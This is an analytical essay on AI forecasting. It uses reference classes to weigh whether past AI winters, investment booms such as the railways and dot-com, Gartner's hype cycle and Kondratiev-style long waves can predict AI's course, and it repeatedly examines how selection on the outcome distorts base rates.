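| Around 1970 | A few hundred words, with a pause after each | 1,500 (Mac Hack, 1967) |
| 1976–77 | About 1,000 words of continuous speech on a restricted subject | 2,000 (Chess 4.5) |
| 1988–90 | 5,000 words of continuous speech, on a personal computer | 2,550 (Deep Thought) |
| 1997 | 23,000 words of continuous speech, in a product on general sale | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, rated about 2,800 |

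Neither the chess series nor the speech recognition series shows a winter in the 1970s. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year both in the decade to 1977 and in the following eleven years. Lighthill had written in his report that machines could learn to recognise different speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Within four years of the report's publication, a Carnegie Mellon system came close to meeting the speech programme's 1,000-word target, and may have exceeded it.

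The second slump is less clear in chess. From 1988 to 1997 the gain was nearer 28 points a year, but Kasparov's rating is on the international scale, which differs from the American one, and a single six-game match is a crude measurement. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary PC beat the next world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Speech recognition improved faster than before. The vocabulary of the systems in the table grew by about 12% a year from 1976 to 1990 and by about 24% a year from 1990 to 1997. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's later Communications of the ACM article on these years, states on its title page that AI "got more interesting" after people stopped caring.

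This does not show that AI as a whole was unaffected, for two reasons. First, much of the progress came from faster computers, which the wider computer industry would have built regardless of AI grants. An IBM program of the late 1970s needed about an hour to decode one sentence, and better hardware alone would have shortened that enormously. Second, the series were selected on the outcome. Chess and speech have long records partly because people kept finding them worth measuring, and nobody kept an annual rating for common-sense reasoning. The largest attempt at such reasoning, the Cyc project of the 1980s, was supposed to collect enough hand-written facts that it could then learn by reading books and newspapers. It has since grown to 30 million rules without achieving this.

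The 1970s look like a winter in British funding and American basic research, but not in headcount, print or the two measured capabilities. The period after 1987 looks like a winter in commercial investment and print, and later in DARPA's basic research budget. The two capability series kept rising, though chess perhaps rose more slowly.

### Forecasts of a third winter

People have predicted another winter throughout the current boom, often without specifying which of these things would decline. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, declared in a widely read blog post that one was "well on its way". He thought that leading researchers were losing their enthusiasm and that extra computing power was bringing diminishing returns. He also expected self-driving cars to disappoint, and two months earlier an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He was partly right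 about the cars, since Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down in 2022. But he was wrong about computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, used far more of it than its predecessors and could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi published an essay in 2020 called *AI and Its New Winter*, which was mainly about expectations. He thought inflated hopes would give way to disappointment, and warned against an excessive backlash when they did. The forecast is hard to score because he set no date or threshold, but expectations soon rose instead. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and had more than 100 million users by January 2023.

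Stanford University's AI Index researchers found that global private investment in AI was 26.7% lower in 2022 than in 2021, as interest rates rose and money left technology companies generally. A forecaster who correctly predicted this drop would still have been badly wrong to take it as evidence that the technology had stalled, since ChatGPT was released the same year.

In a March 2022 essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger language models would remain unreliable and that progress required combining them with older, rule-based AI. Deep learning had not hit a wall. GPT-4 arrived a year later and did far better than earlier models on professional and academic examinations, and models have since progressed to software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Marcus had a better case on reliability, because models still invent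 facts. Many current systems also use conventional programs such as calculators and proof checkers, which is closer to his recommendation than just building a bigger network.

After the cool reception of GPT-5 in August 2025, some forecasters expected progress to slow and others expected investment to collapse. Fifteen months later, neither had happened. Models were improving faster than before, and most American venture capital was going to AI companies. *The prospect of an AI winter* gives a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, which could still be too low. A prediction that winter is inevitable can't be proved wrong, because it sets no date.

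The best forecast of an AI winter also made the term familiar. At a conference in 1984, in the middle of the expert-systems boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to imagine the next five years going badly. In his scenario, which Haigh quotes at length, Strategic Computing would collapse when its autonomous vehicles failed, Japan's rival Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

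In his lecture slides, Haigh judges that all of this had happened by 1989. That is slightly generous, because the Japanese project ran until 1992 and a few of the start-ups prospered. McDermott also presented his scenario as a worst case and called it unlikely. Even so, he gave a date and named the programmes to watch, which most later forecasters have not done. His scenario did not depend on a cycle. The name "AI winter" alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared after a nuclear war, and nobody expected nuclear winters to recur every few years.

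## Investment booms and the choice of which ones to count

The AI winters were slumps in a small research field, but AI companies now spend enough to affect US economic growth. Forecasters who expect the boom to end badly therefore often compare it with the railway and early internet booms. The two most doubtful assumptions in this comparison are that the past booms were not chosen because of how they ended, and that the present boom is of the same kind.

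### The railway and dot-com comparisons

Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, compares the building of AI data centres with the American railway boom that ended in the panic of 1873. Railway companies doubled the network from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and paid for more than three-quarters of the work by selling bonds. By late 1872 barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific Northwest. He raised only $14 million, then began lending the railway his depositors' money, and his bank closed on 18 September 1873. Within two years a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest. Ahamed fears that AI companies are heading the same way. Each has reason to spend more than makes sense for the industry as a whole, they increasingly borrow to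 do it, and war in the Middle East has unsettled the markets they borrow from, as the Franco-Prussian War did for Cooke.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, saw a resemblance between AI and earlier booms in canals, railways and the internet. Those booms ended in a "reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions", the BIS wrote in a report quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026).

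In *Is the AI Spending Bubble About to Burst?*, Clemen (2026) uses some of the same history but reaches the opposite forecast. He proposes a "Rule of 25", under which a great investment boom becomes dangerous once total spending reaches about 25% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). He bases the rule on the railways before 1873, the electrification and industrial boom of the 1920s, and the dot-com boom. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so the AI boom would become dangerous near $7.5 trillion in total spending, which Clemen expects the industry to approach only in the early 2030s.

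The rule fits poorly with the averages for earlier buildouts in Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). The interstate highways cost 1.6% of GDP a year from 1956 to 1973, or about 29% in all, but governments paid for them and no investor panic followed. Telecommunications and fibre averaged 0.8% a year from 1996 to 2003, or only about 6% in all, and that boom ended in a crash. The dot-com boom reaches a quarter of GDP only on a much broader count. For example, all investment in information technology rose from 3% of GDP to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000, according to Ahamed, which would add up to about 24%. But then today's total should also include ordinary office computing, and it would reach 25% much sooner than Clemen expects.

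Even three sound cases would not give a usable threshold. Clemen's figures are approximate. If the true figures were 20%, 25% and 30%, the 95% prediction interval for the next boom would run from zero to 50% of GDP, or $15 trillion.

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses a more elaborate benchmark with five gauges: strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, valuations and the quality of funding (Fortune, 2025). Three gauges in the red zone mean a bubble. Azhar tested the gauges against past booms and busts, which is better than not testing them, but anyone who can adjust five thresholds after seeing a handful of booms can easily make them fit.

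### How large AI investment is

Estimates of American AI investment in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts it at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports the research firm TS Lombard's forecast of about 2% for the whole year. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service) gives a projection of close to $600 billion, also about 2% of GDP.

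Part of the gap comes from method. Juniewicz works for the research group Epoch AI, which counts data-centre construction, networking equipment, and only the part of computer spending that exceeds the earlier trend. Spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP in the same quarter, twice its average for 2015 to 2022.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% is a projected average share of GDP for 2025 to 2032. He multiplies the cost of one large 200-megawatt campus, about $8.2 billion, by the thousand such campuses that developers have announced or planned. He then divides the total, $8.2 trillion, by projected GDP over those eight years, allowing for growth.

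The comparison with earlier booms depends on whether the forecaster uses averages or peaks. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* gives the peak figure for British railways.

| Boom | Measure | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | Peak, 1847 | 13% |
| American railways | Peak, early 1870s | Nearly 5% |
| American railways | Average, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | Average, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
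| American electrification | Average, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| American IT investment | Peak, around 2000 | Nearly 5% |
| American telecoms and fibre | Average, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| AI | Forecast for 2026 | 2% |
| AI | Projected average, 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

A writer can make AI look unprecedented by comparing the last row with the railway average, or modest by comparing the first quarter of 2026 with the railway peak. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* says AI spending already exceeds the internet boom's peak relative to GDP. That may be true if the boom is measured by telecoms and fibre investment, but it is far from true if it is measured by all IT investment.

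The projection also assumes that developers build everything they have announced, up to 200 gigawatts of new capacity, compared with about 50 gigawatts in service in the country now. If they built half of it, spending would average 1.4% of GDP, below both the railways and the highways. Companies tend to cancel projects in a bust, so a forecaster who uses the full 2.8% as evidence of a coming bust is counting spending that the bust would prevent.

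### Whether AI is the same kind of boom

Size alone doesn't put AI in the same reference class as the railways. People who reject the comparison usually point to who is paying. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) notes that the biggest investments come directly from large, profitable companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, whereas venture capital and growth funds supplied most of the money in earlier technology booms. Fortune (2026) adds that today's large AI companies have less debt relative to earnings than did firms like WorldCom, the telecoms company that collapsed in 2002.

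This difference is shrinking. The BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate but expected firms to turn from their own cash to debt. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside financing will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed between 2025 and 2028, and that debt will make up about 40% of the total.

That is well below the three-quarters or more that the American railways borrowed. But the technology companies pay for most of the chips, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, where debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost. AI therefore looks much safer than the railways judging by Microsoft's accounts, but rather similar judging by a single data centre.

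Whether a technology produces a bubble may depend more on how people can invest in it than on the technology itself. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch describe two launches of Charles Brush's electric street lamps. In Cleveland, Ohio, a circle of wealthy businessmen owned the shares and rarely sold them, and there was no bubble. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and let people buy shares two weeks before they had to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and in mid-May the leading firm's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

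The base rate of busts depends on how booms are counted. Electric lighting could be one boom that ended in a bust or two booms, only one of which did, and the technology alone doesn't determine which count is right.

AI resembles London in this respect because the public can easily buy shares in companies that do little besides AI. Warren and Gildea list this and outside money among the traits that AI shares with past busts. They also find one important difference, that earlier builders expanded faster than paying demand and AI companies so far have not. Nobody can judge from these traits how the AI boom will end without knowing how often booms with each trait ended well.

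### Racehorses and remembered booms

Goldfarb and Kirsch use an imaginary horse breeder to explain the problem. The breeder studies the diets of every horse that has won the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, and finds that most ate more oats and grain than vegetables. That finding is no reason to change what other horses eat, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same food. To learn whether diet matters, the breeder has to study the losers too.

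Many accounts of investment booms cover only the ones that crashed. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners claims that a single boom-and-bust pattern has repeated "many times", and cites the South Sea Bubble, canal mania and the panics of 1825 and 1837. Like a list of AI winters, its list contains only episodes that ended badly. Ahamed's warning draws on "every capital mania I have studied", but he is a historian of financial disasters. Takshashila's list of earlier technology booms also includes mobile internet and cloud computing, which produced no crash on the scale of 2000 and appear in few warnings about AI.

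This is selection on the outcome, and it can strongly distort a base rate. Suppose there have been 100 investment booms and half of them ended in a bust. A forecaster has heard of 90% of the busts, because they ruined people and filled the newspapers, but only 20% of the booms that ended quietly. The forecaster then knows of 55 booms, and 45 of them, or 82%, ended in a bust, although the true share is 50%.

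More cases don't help if people remember them in the same lopsided way. With 2,000 booms, the forecaster would remember 1,100 and still estimate that 82% ended in busts, now with a very narrow interval around that figure. The distortion is easiest to correct using odds, the number of busts for each soft landing. Remembering 90% of busts but only 20% of soft landings multiplies the true odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so dividing the remembered odds by 4.5 corrects them. If the same recall rates had produced an apparent base rate of three in four, the odds would fall from 3 to 1 to 2 to 3, making the true share of busts 40%.

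Optimists can make the opposite mistake by counting Amazon and leaving out eToys. In February 2000 investors valued eToys, an online toy shop, at $7.7 billion, although its sales the year before had been $30 million. It closed in March 2001.

The economist Robert Shiller offered a reason why memory works like this. In his 2017 paper *Narrative Economics*, he argued that stories about the economy spread like diseases, and borrowed a model that epidemiologists have used since the 1920s. If *S* is the share of people who have not yet heard a story and *I* the share who are telling it, the number of tellers changes according to

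dI/dt = c·S·I − r·I,

where *c* measures how readily people pass the story on and *r* how quickly they lose interest. The story spreads while c·S is greater than *r*, and then dies away. Neither number depends on whether the story is true or typical. One of Shiller's examples was the tale that the economist Arthur Laffer sketched his curve relating tax rates to revenue on a restaurant napkin. The napkin made the story easy to pass on, though Laffer himself doubted that he would have defaced a cloth one.

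In this model, fairly small differences in how well a story spreads become large differences in how many people hear it. If each teller initially passes the story of a bust on to about 2.6 people, it eventually reaches 90% of the population, while the story of a soft landing, passed on to about 1.1 people, reaches only 20%. These are the percentages in the example above, so a true base rate of 50% can look like 82% when stories of busts spread only a little over twice as well as stories of soft landings.

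The fall of Jay Cooke makes a good story because it has a famous banker, a friend in the White House and a date on which the money ran out. By November 2026 the story had reached American public radio, where Here and Now's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) compared the two booms. It would be hard to make a radio segment about a network that investors financed sensibly and finished on schedule.

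Goldfarb and Kirsch think good stories also help cause bubbles. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic preceded a wave of 127 share offerings by aviation companies, whereas the laser and polyester had no comparable event and no boom and bust. If they are right, technologies that are easy to talk about are both more likely to have bubbles and more likely to come to mind when someone looks for a precedent. AI is easy to talk about, so it may belong with these technologies, but showing that would require comparing them with technologies that people talked about less.

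### Studies that count the booms that ended well

Several researchers have tried to study the unsuccessful cases too. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You did so for share prices in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), and Alina Sorescu and colleagues did so for major innovations in 2018. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites the Sorescu result as evidence that technology bubbles are more common than not. Deutsche Bank's study of two centuries of technologies appeared around the start of December 2026, and *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, summarizes its main results.

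| Study | Sample | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | 58 major innovations, 1850–1970, then 30 later ones | A large rise and fall in share prices, with many novice investors and a popular story | Bubbles for some innovations and not for others |
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations, 1825–2000 | A bubble in share prices after the innovation went on sale | 37 of 51, or 73% |
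| Greenwood, Shleifer and You | 40 run-ups in American industries since the 1920s | A doubling in two years, also relative to the market, then a fall of 40% or more within two years | 21 of 40, or 53% |
| Gildea | About 200 buildout booms among nearly 800 technologies | An investment boom that needed a large physical buildout, then a bust | About three in four |
| Deutsche Bank | 19 technologies over 200 years | Five warning signals in share prices | A median fall of 67% when three signals were present |

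Sorescu and colleagues found that 73% of innovations had a bubble, counting innovations that never boomed in the total. Gildea found that about 75% of booms ended in a bust, so the two percentages are similar but measure different things. AI is already booming, so Gildea's figure and that of Greenwood, Shleifer and You are closer to what a forecaster needs, although those two figures differ from each other.

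Chance does not explain the disagreement very well. With Laplace's uniform prior, 21 crashes in 40 run-ups give a 95% interval of about 37% to 67%, entirely below Gildea's 69% to 80%. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. EconoFact distinguishes bubbles in share prices from overbuilding in the real economy, though it says the two typically occur together. Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied run-ups in share prices, in ordinary industries as well as new technologies, while Gildea studied booms in which companies had to build something large before customers arrived. If overbuilding is what makes a boom dangerous, Gildea's reference class suits AI better.

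Gildea's count is more likely to miss booms that ended quietly, though. Greenwood, Shleifer and You used every industry in a database of share prices, so they could see a soft landing as easily as a crash. A researcher who goes back three centuries has to rely on surviving records, and a boom that faded gently in 1790 probably left fewer of them than one that ruined its investors. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is in Gildea's data. He and Warren report that in the busts, shares fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, but their summary doesn't include the minimum fall that counted as a bust. If that minimum was low, some of his busts would be what other people call corrections.

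The 40 run-ups are not all independent, because several of the industries took off together in the late 1920s or the late 1990s. Software, computers and microchips in 1999 look more like one episode than three, so the true interval is wider than 37% to 67%. Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that crashes were more likely after steeper rises. When an industry had beaten the market by 150 percentage points in two years, the chance of a crash was about 80%. Yet returns after a run-up were not unusually low on average, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed, so the 53% chance of a crash did not give investors a good reason to sell.

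Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to explain bubbles as well as count them, and concluded that four factors make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who will profit, companies that depend almost entirely on the new technology, stories that align people's expectations, and an influx of novice investors. They then applied this framework, unchanged, to 30 later technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. Testing a fixed framework on new cases is the best protection against overfitting, but few writers on booms do it.

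Two features of their study limit what it can show about AI. They call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novice investors and a popular story were present, so the link between bubbles and two of the four factors is partly true by definition. They also took their innovations from research on long waves in the economy, which covers technologies that became important, so their sample omits technologies that attracted investors but never became important. Any list of "major innovations" probably omits them too.

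Deutsche Bank's results are the most precise but also the least reliable. According to 财联社, three of the bank's five signals are now present: leading AI shares have doubled in two years, they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50%, and the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average. The two signals not yet present are the largest AI shares pulling far ahead of the smaller ones and the number of listed AI companies doubling in three years.

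The first two signals overlap heavily, since shares that have doubled have usually also beaten the market. The 67% must rest on very few cases. If the 19 technologies were spread evenly over the six possible scores, from no signals to five, about three technologies would have shown exactly three signals. *Achtung* (Werther, 2026) quotes the bank's analysts as saying that more signals have historically meant a higher probability of a sharp fall, but that history does not necessarily mean one is imminent.

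中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026) reports that shares in seven past information technologies peaked relative to the market a median of about 5.4 years after the technology's commercial launch. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that points to the spring of 2028. But with only seven technologies, the median is just the timing of the fourth peak. Even if AI is exchangeable with the other seven, there is only a 75% chance that its peak, timed from launch, will fall between the earliest and the latest of theirs.

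For a boom like this one, a base rate between a half and three-quarters seems defensible. That is high enough to worry lenders but well below the 100% implied by "every capital mania", and we can't use any of these studies to date the bust to within a year or two.

### What a bust would mean for AI capability

The railways and the internet both kept growing after their investors lost money. Ahamed estimates that the panic of 1873 set back the American rail network by about five years. Two smaller booms and busts followed, but the network grew from 70,000 miles in 1872 to more than 160,000 in 1890. The Economist recounts that railway investment in Britain fell by half after 1847 and unemployment doubled, but the mania had already built the backbone of the country's railways.

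Shareholders in internet companies waited much longer to recover their losses. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that the Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, lost nearly 77% between March 2000 and September 2002 and did not regain its earlier value, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018. Meanwhile, the number of people online rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. A forecaster who concluded from the crash that the internet had failed would have been proved wrong within a few years.

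A bust in AI would be weak evidence that the models had stopped improving, because booms often end in busts for other reasons. Deutsche Bank's analysts found that recessions or tighter credit usually set off past shakeouts, and neither has much to do with how well a technology works. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI progress will stall, and that a bust has a 95% chance of happening if it does and a 70% chance if it doesn't. A bust should then raise the forecaster's estimate of a stall from 25% to only 31%. If the boom continued, the estimate should fall to about 5%, so continued investment would be the more informative result.

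A bust could still *cause* progress to slow. After the London crash of 1882, gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a law that held back electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that much of London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris were lit. AI may be more vulnerable than the railways were, because each new generation of models has needed more training compute than the last, and that compute requires funding.

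After a crash, AI companies would also be left with less usable infrastructure than railway and telecoms companies were. Track laid in 1872 could carry trains for decades, and the fibre that telecoms companies buried in the 1990s was still useful when people began to watch films online. The buildings and power lines of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would last, but about two-thirds of its cost is computing hardware, which better chips can make obsolete within a few years. Researchers might find computing unusually cheap for the first year or two, as bankrupt firms sold it off. After that, anyone who wanted to train a larger model would have to buy new chips and borrow from lenders who had just lost money on the old ones.

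## Hype cycles and long waves tested against many technologies

The studies of investment booms estimate how often a boom ends in a bust. Some forecasters make the stronger claim that new technologies pass through fixed stages in a fixed order, so anyone who knows AI's current stage also knows what comes next. In 2024 the economics commentator Noah Smith predicted that AI would be "just like every other technology", with an expensive buildout, a huge bust and then a slow revival as people learned to use it. The hype cycle, from the research firm Gartner, applies the idea of fixed stages to single technologies over years or decades, while theories of long waves apply it to the whole economy over about half a century.

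### Gartner's five stages

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995. According to the technology writer David Gerard, she adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. Gartner describes five stages:

1. *Innovation Trigger*: a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
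2. *Peak of Inflated Expectations*: a number of success stories appear, often alongside many failures.
3. *Trough of Disillusionment*: trials disappoint, interest wanes and some suppliers fail.
4. *Slope of Enlightenment*: companies learn what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
5. *Plateau of Productivity*: mainstream adoption takes off.

In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote that most technologies follow this pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". People get excited too early and disappointed too soon, whatever the invention. Linden and Fenn put adoption at less than 5% of the intended users in the trough and about 30% at the start of the plateau.

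Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. At first they rely mainly on the amount of hype, and later on the technology's maturity and number of users. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* lists share prices, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the analysts' evidence. A technology can occupy several positions at once. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope in call centres but in the trough on desktop computers.

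Linden and Fenn also listed many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies stall for years, others become extinct before the plateau, and "phoenix" technologies alternate between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They called AI a phoenix. If technologies can skip stages, repeat them or die partway, almost any history fits the theory, and a forecaster can't infer the next stage from the current one.

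### Generative AI on the curve

In August 2023, Gartner (2023) placed generative AI, which produces text, images and code, at the peak of the hype cycle and expected transformational benefits within two to five years. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed it past the peak by June 2024. But on 20 August Gartner (2024) placed it "at the very Peak" in corporate finance, and a day later Gartner (2024) called it "over the Peak" among emerging technologies generally. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the trough on the 2025 chart.

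Neither the models' capabilities nor their number of users followed this path. The table compares Gartner's placements with OpenAI's counts of ChatGPT users and METR's estimates of models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Year | Gartner's placement | Time horizon of a leading model | Weekly ChatGPT users |
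|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At the peak | About 5 minutes (GPT-4) | 100 million |
| 2024 | Over the peak | About 20 minutes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 200 million |
| 2025 | In the trough | About 2 hours (GPT-5) | 700 million |

In the summer of 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the trough did not mean that the technology was stalling.

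Corporate adoption of AI fits the hype cycle better than consumer use does. Only about 5% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services in mid-2024, close to Linden and Fenn's figure for the trough. In 2025, according to BigDATAwire, Gartner found that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI, and many projects were stalling. So a technology can be in the trough for corporate buyers while hundreds of millions of people use it every week.

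Gartner's (2026) summary of its October 2026 chart focuses on costs, oversight and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and gives no position for generative AI. It reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. The 17% figure is well above the 5% mark, which would suggest that agents have left the trough. But Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, which seems more consistent with a trough still to come.

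### How many technologies complete the cycle

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany looked for a study that had checked Gartner's old charts, found none and did the work himself. His article, republished as Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), begins with the 1995 chart. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming became ubiquitous, emergent computing disappeared from view, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades to mature. In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He suggested that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

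The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work with more of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that enter the trough, about six in ten do not recover. Railways and the internet completed the cycle. Cloud computing spread without a bust, while home 3D printing had a bust and never recovered.

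If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of them entered the trough, because the 40% of those that recovered make up a fifth of the whole set. Roughly 20% of all technologies fell in and recovered, 30% fell in and stayed there, and 50% never fell in. A forecaster who assumes that a technology in the trough will recover is treating a 40% chance as a near certainty.

The 40% figure is uncertain, because a technology that has not recovered may still do so. A researcher who did the same count in 2010 might well have put neural networks among the failures. The figure was also a poor guide to generative AI, whose use was growing quickly when the article appeared in August 2024.

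Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the theory, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases, and found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. They proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

Gartner's charts are hard to use as a test of the hype cycle. In 2024 its analysts dropped AI teaching kits from the AI chart because of "a lack of hype" and moved cloud AI services backwards. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 but had never been at the peak. If analysts remove technologies when people lose interest in them, the later stages will mostly contain those that kept people's interest. This is selection on the outcome again, and it makes recovery look more common than it is.

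Mood is also difficult to measure. The management scholar Ethan Mollick told The Economist that because the data were "vibe-based", it was hard to say much definitively. Expectations have no natural unit, and Linden and Fenn gave each technology its own vertical scale, so a minor technology at its peak could have less publicity than a major one in its trough. They also allowed anything from two years to two decades for a technology to move along the whole curve. The analysts also know the curve when they place technologies on it. If they put a technology in the trough partly because it was at the peak last year, its position isn't independent evidence for the theory.

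Part of the hype cycle is true by definition, because attention always falls after its peak. The only substantial prediction is the recovery. To test it properly, a researcher would have to choose the technologies before knowing how they turned out, pick one measure of attention, such as their share of newspaper articles, and decide in advance what counts as a recovery.

### Long waves and technological revolutions

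In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed that capitalist economies move in waves of about 50 years. He worked mainly from prices, but also used data on interest rates, wages, trade and production. He attributed the waves to investment in long-lived assets such as railways and canals, which countries build in bursts when capital is plentiful. His data covered only two and a half waves, and he admitted that this was too few to prove the waves were cyclical, though he thought they very probably were.

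Later economists put more weight on technology. Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, recounts Joseph Schumpeter's 1939 argument that major innovations cluster during slumps and create the industries that lead the next expansion. Simon Kuznets immediately doubted both that the waves existed and that Schumpeter's explanation was right. Christopher Freeman later argued that the timing of an invention matters less than its spread, because some technologies need decades of improvement before they can drive growth.

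Carlota Perez developed this line of thought into a sequence of stages in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). When an old set of industries matures, investors look for better returns and put money into a new technology and the infrastructure it needs. Speculation grows into a bubble, which crashes. Governments and companies then reform their institutions around the technology, and it spreads through the rest of the economy, often in a "golden age" like the one after the Second World War. Perez counts five of these revolutions, of which four have run their course. Her starting dates differ from those of Ayres:

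| Revolution | Start according to Perez | Start according to Ayres |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | About 1775 |
| Second | 1829, trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive | About 1825 |
| Third | 1875, Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | About 1870 |
| Fourth | 1908, Ford's Model T | Late 1930s |
| Fifth | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 1970s |

Perez and Ayres disagree most about the fourth revolution. Perez starts it with the mass-produced car. Ayres puts the car in the third, with steel and electric power, and starts the fourth about 30 years later, with plastics, electronics and aircraft. Both choices are reasonable, but they give quite different intervals between revolutions.

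The intervals between the starts of Perez's technological revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average 50 years, but the 95% prediction interval from these four values is 50 years plus or minus 48, which would put the start of the sixth revolution anywhere from 1973 to the late 2060s. ChatGPT's appearance 51 years after Intel's microprocessor is therefore weak evidence that AI is the sixth revolution.

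Which crashes count also depends on how the revolutions are dated. Perez finds one crash in the middle of each revolution, including the railway panic of 1847, the Wall Street crash of 1929 and the dot-com crash of 2000. The panic of 1873 came two years before her third revolution began, so she doesn't count it among the five. After 2008, she treated that year's financial crisis and the dot-com crash as two parts of a single turning point. There may be good reasons for each decision, but leaving out one large crash and merging two others makes a regular sequence fairly easy to find.

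Kondratiev's waves have a similar problem. He dated the low points of prices only to within several years, so his second wave could have lasted anywhere from 39 to 52 years. Ayres' dates for British prices imply three regular waves of 57, 55 and 51 years. But he also cites Bieshaar and Kleinknecht, who tested six rival chronologies against output data. They found strong evidence of waves after 1890, but only weak evidence before that in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. By Ayres' dates, Britain completed only one wave between 1890 and 1945. Ayres accepted that there had been waves but doubted that they formed a cycle.

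Since 1945, neither Britain nor the United States has had the long periods of falling prices that made up half of the original long-wave pattern. The change looks like a structural break, because most countries had by then abandoned money freely convertible into gold or silver. People who still believe in long waves have to find them in growth rates, or in prices measured against a moving average.

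### Cycles from random numbers

The statistician Eugen Slutsky, a colleague of Kondratiev's in Moscow, showed in 1927 how easily cycles can arise by chance. He took random digits from a government lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit at each step. When he plotted these moving sums, they rose and fell in waves that closely resembled an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877.

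A shorter example works with the first 20 decimal digits of pi, which behave like random numbers for this purpose:

1 4 1 5 9 2 6 5 3 5 8 9 7 9 3 2 3 8 4 6

Adding them five at a time gives:

20 21 23 27 25 21 27 30 32 38 36 30 24 25 20 23

The digits vary irregularly, but the sums rise from 21 to 38 and then fall to 20, like a boom and a bust. This happens because neighbouring sums share four of their five digits, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. A run of high digits keeps the sum high for several steps, and the sum falls as those digits drop out.

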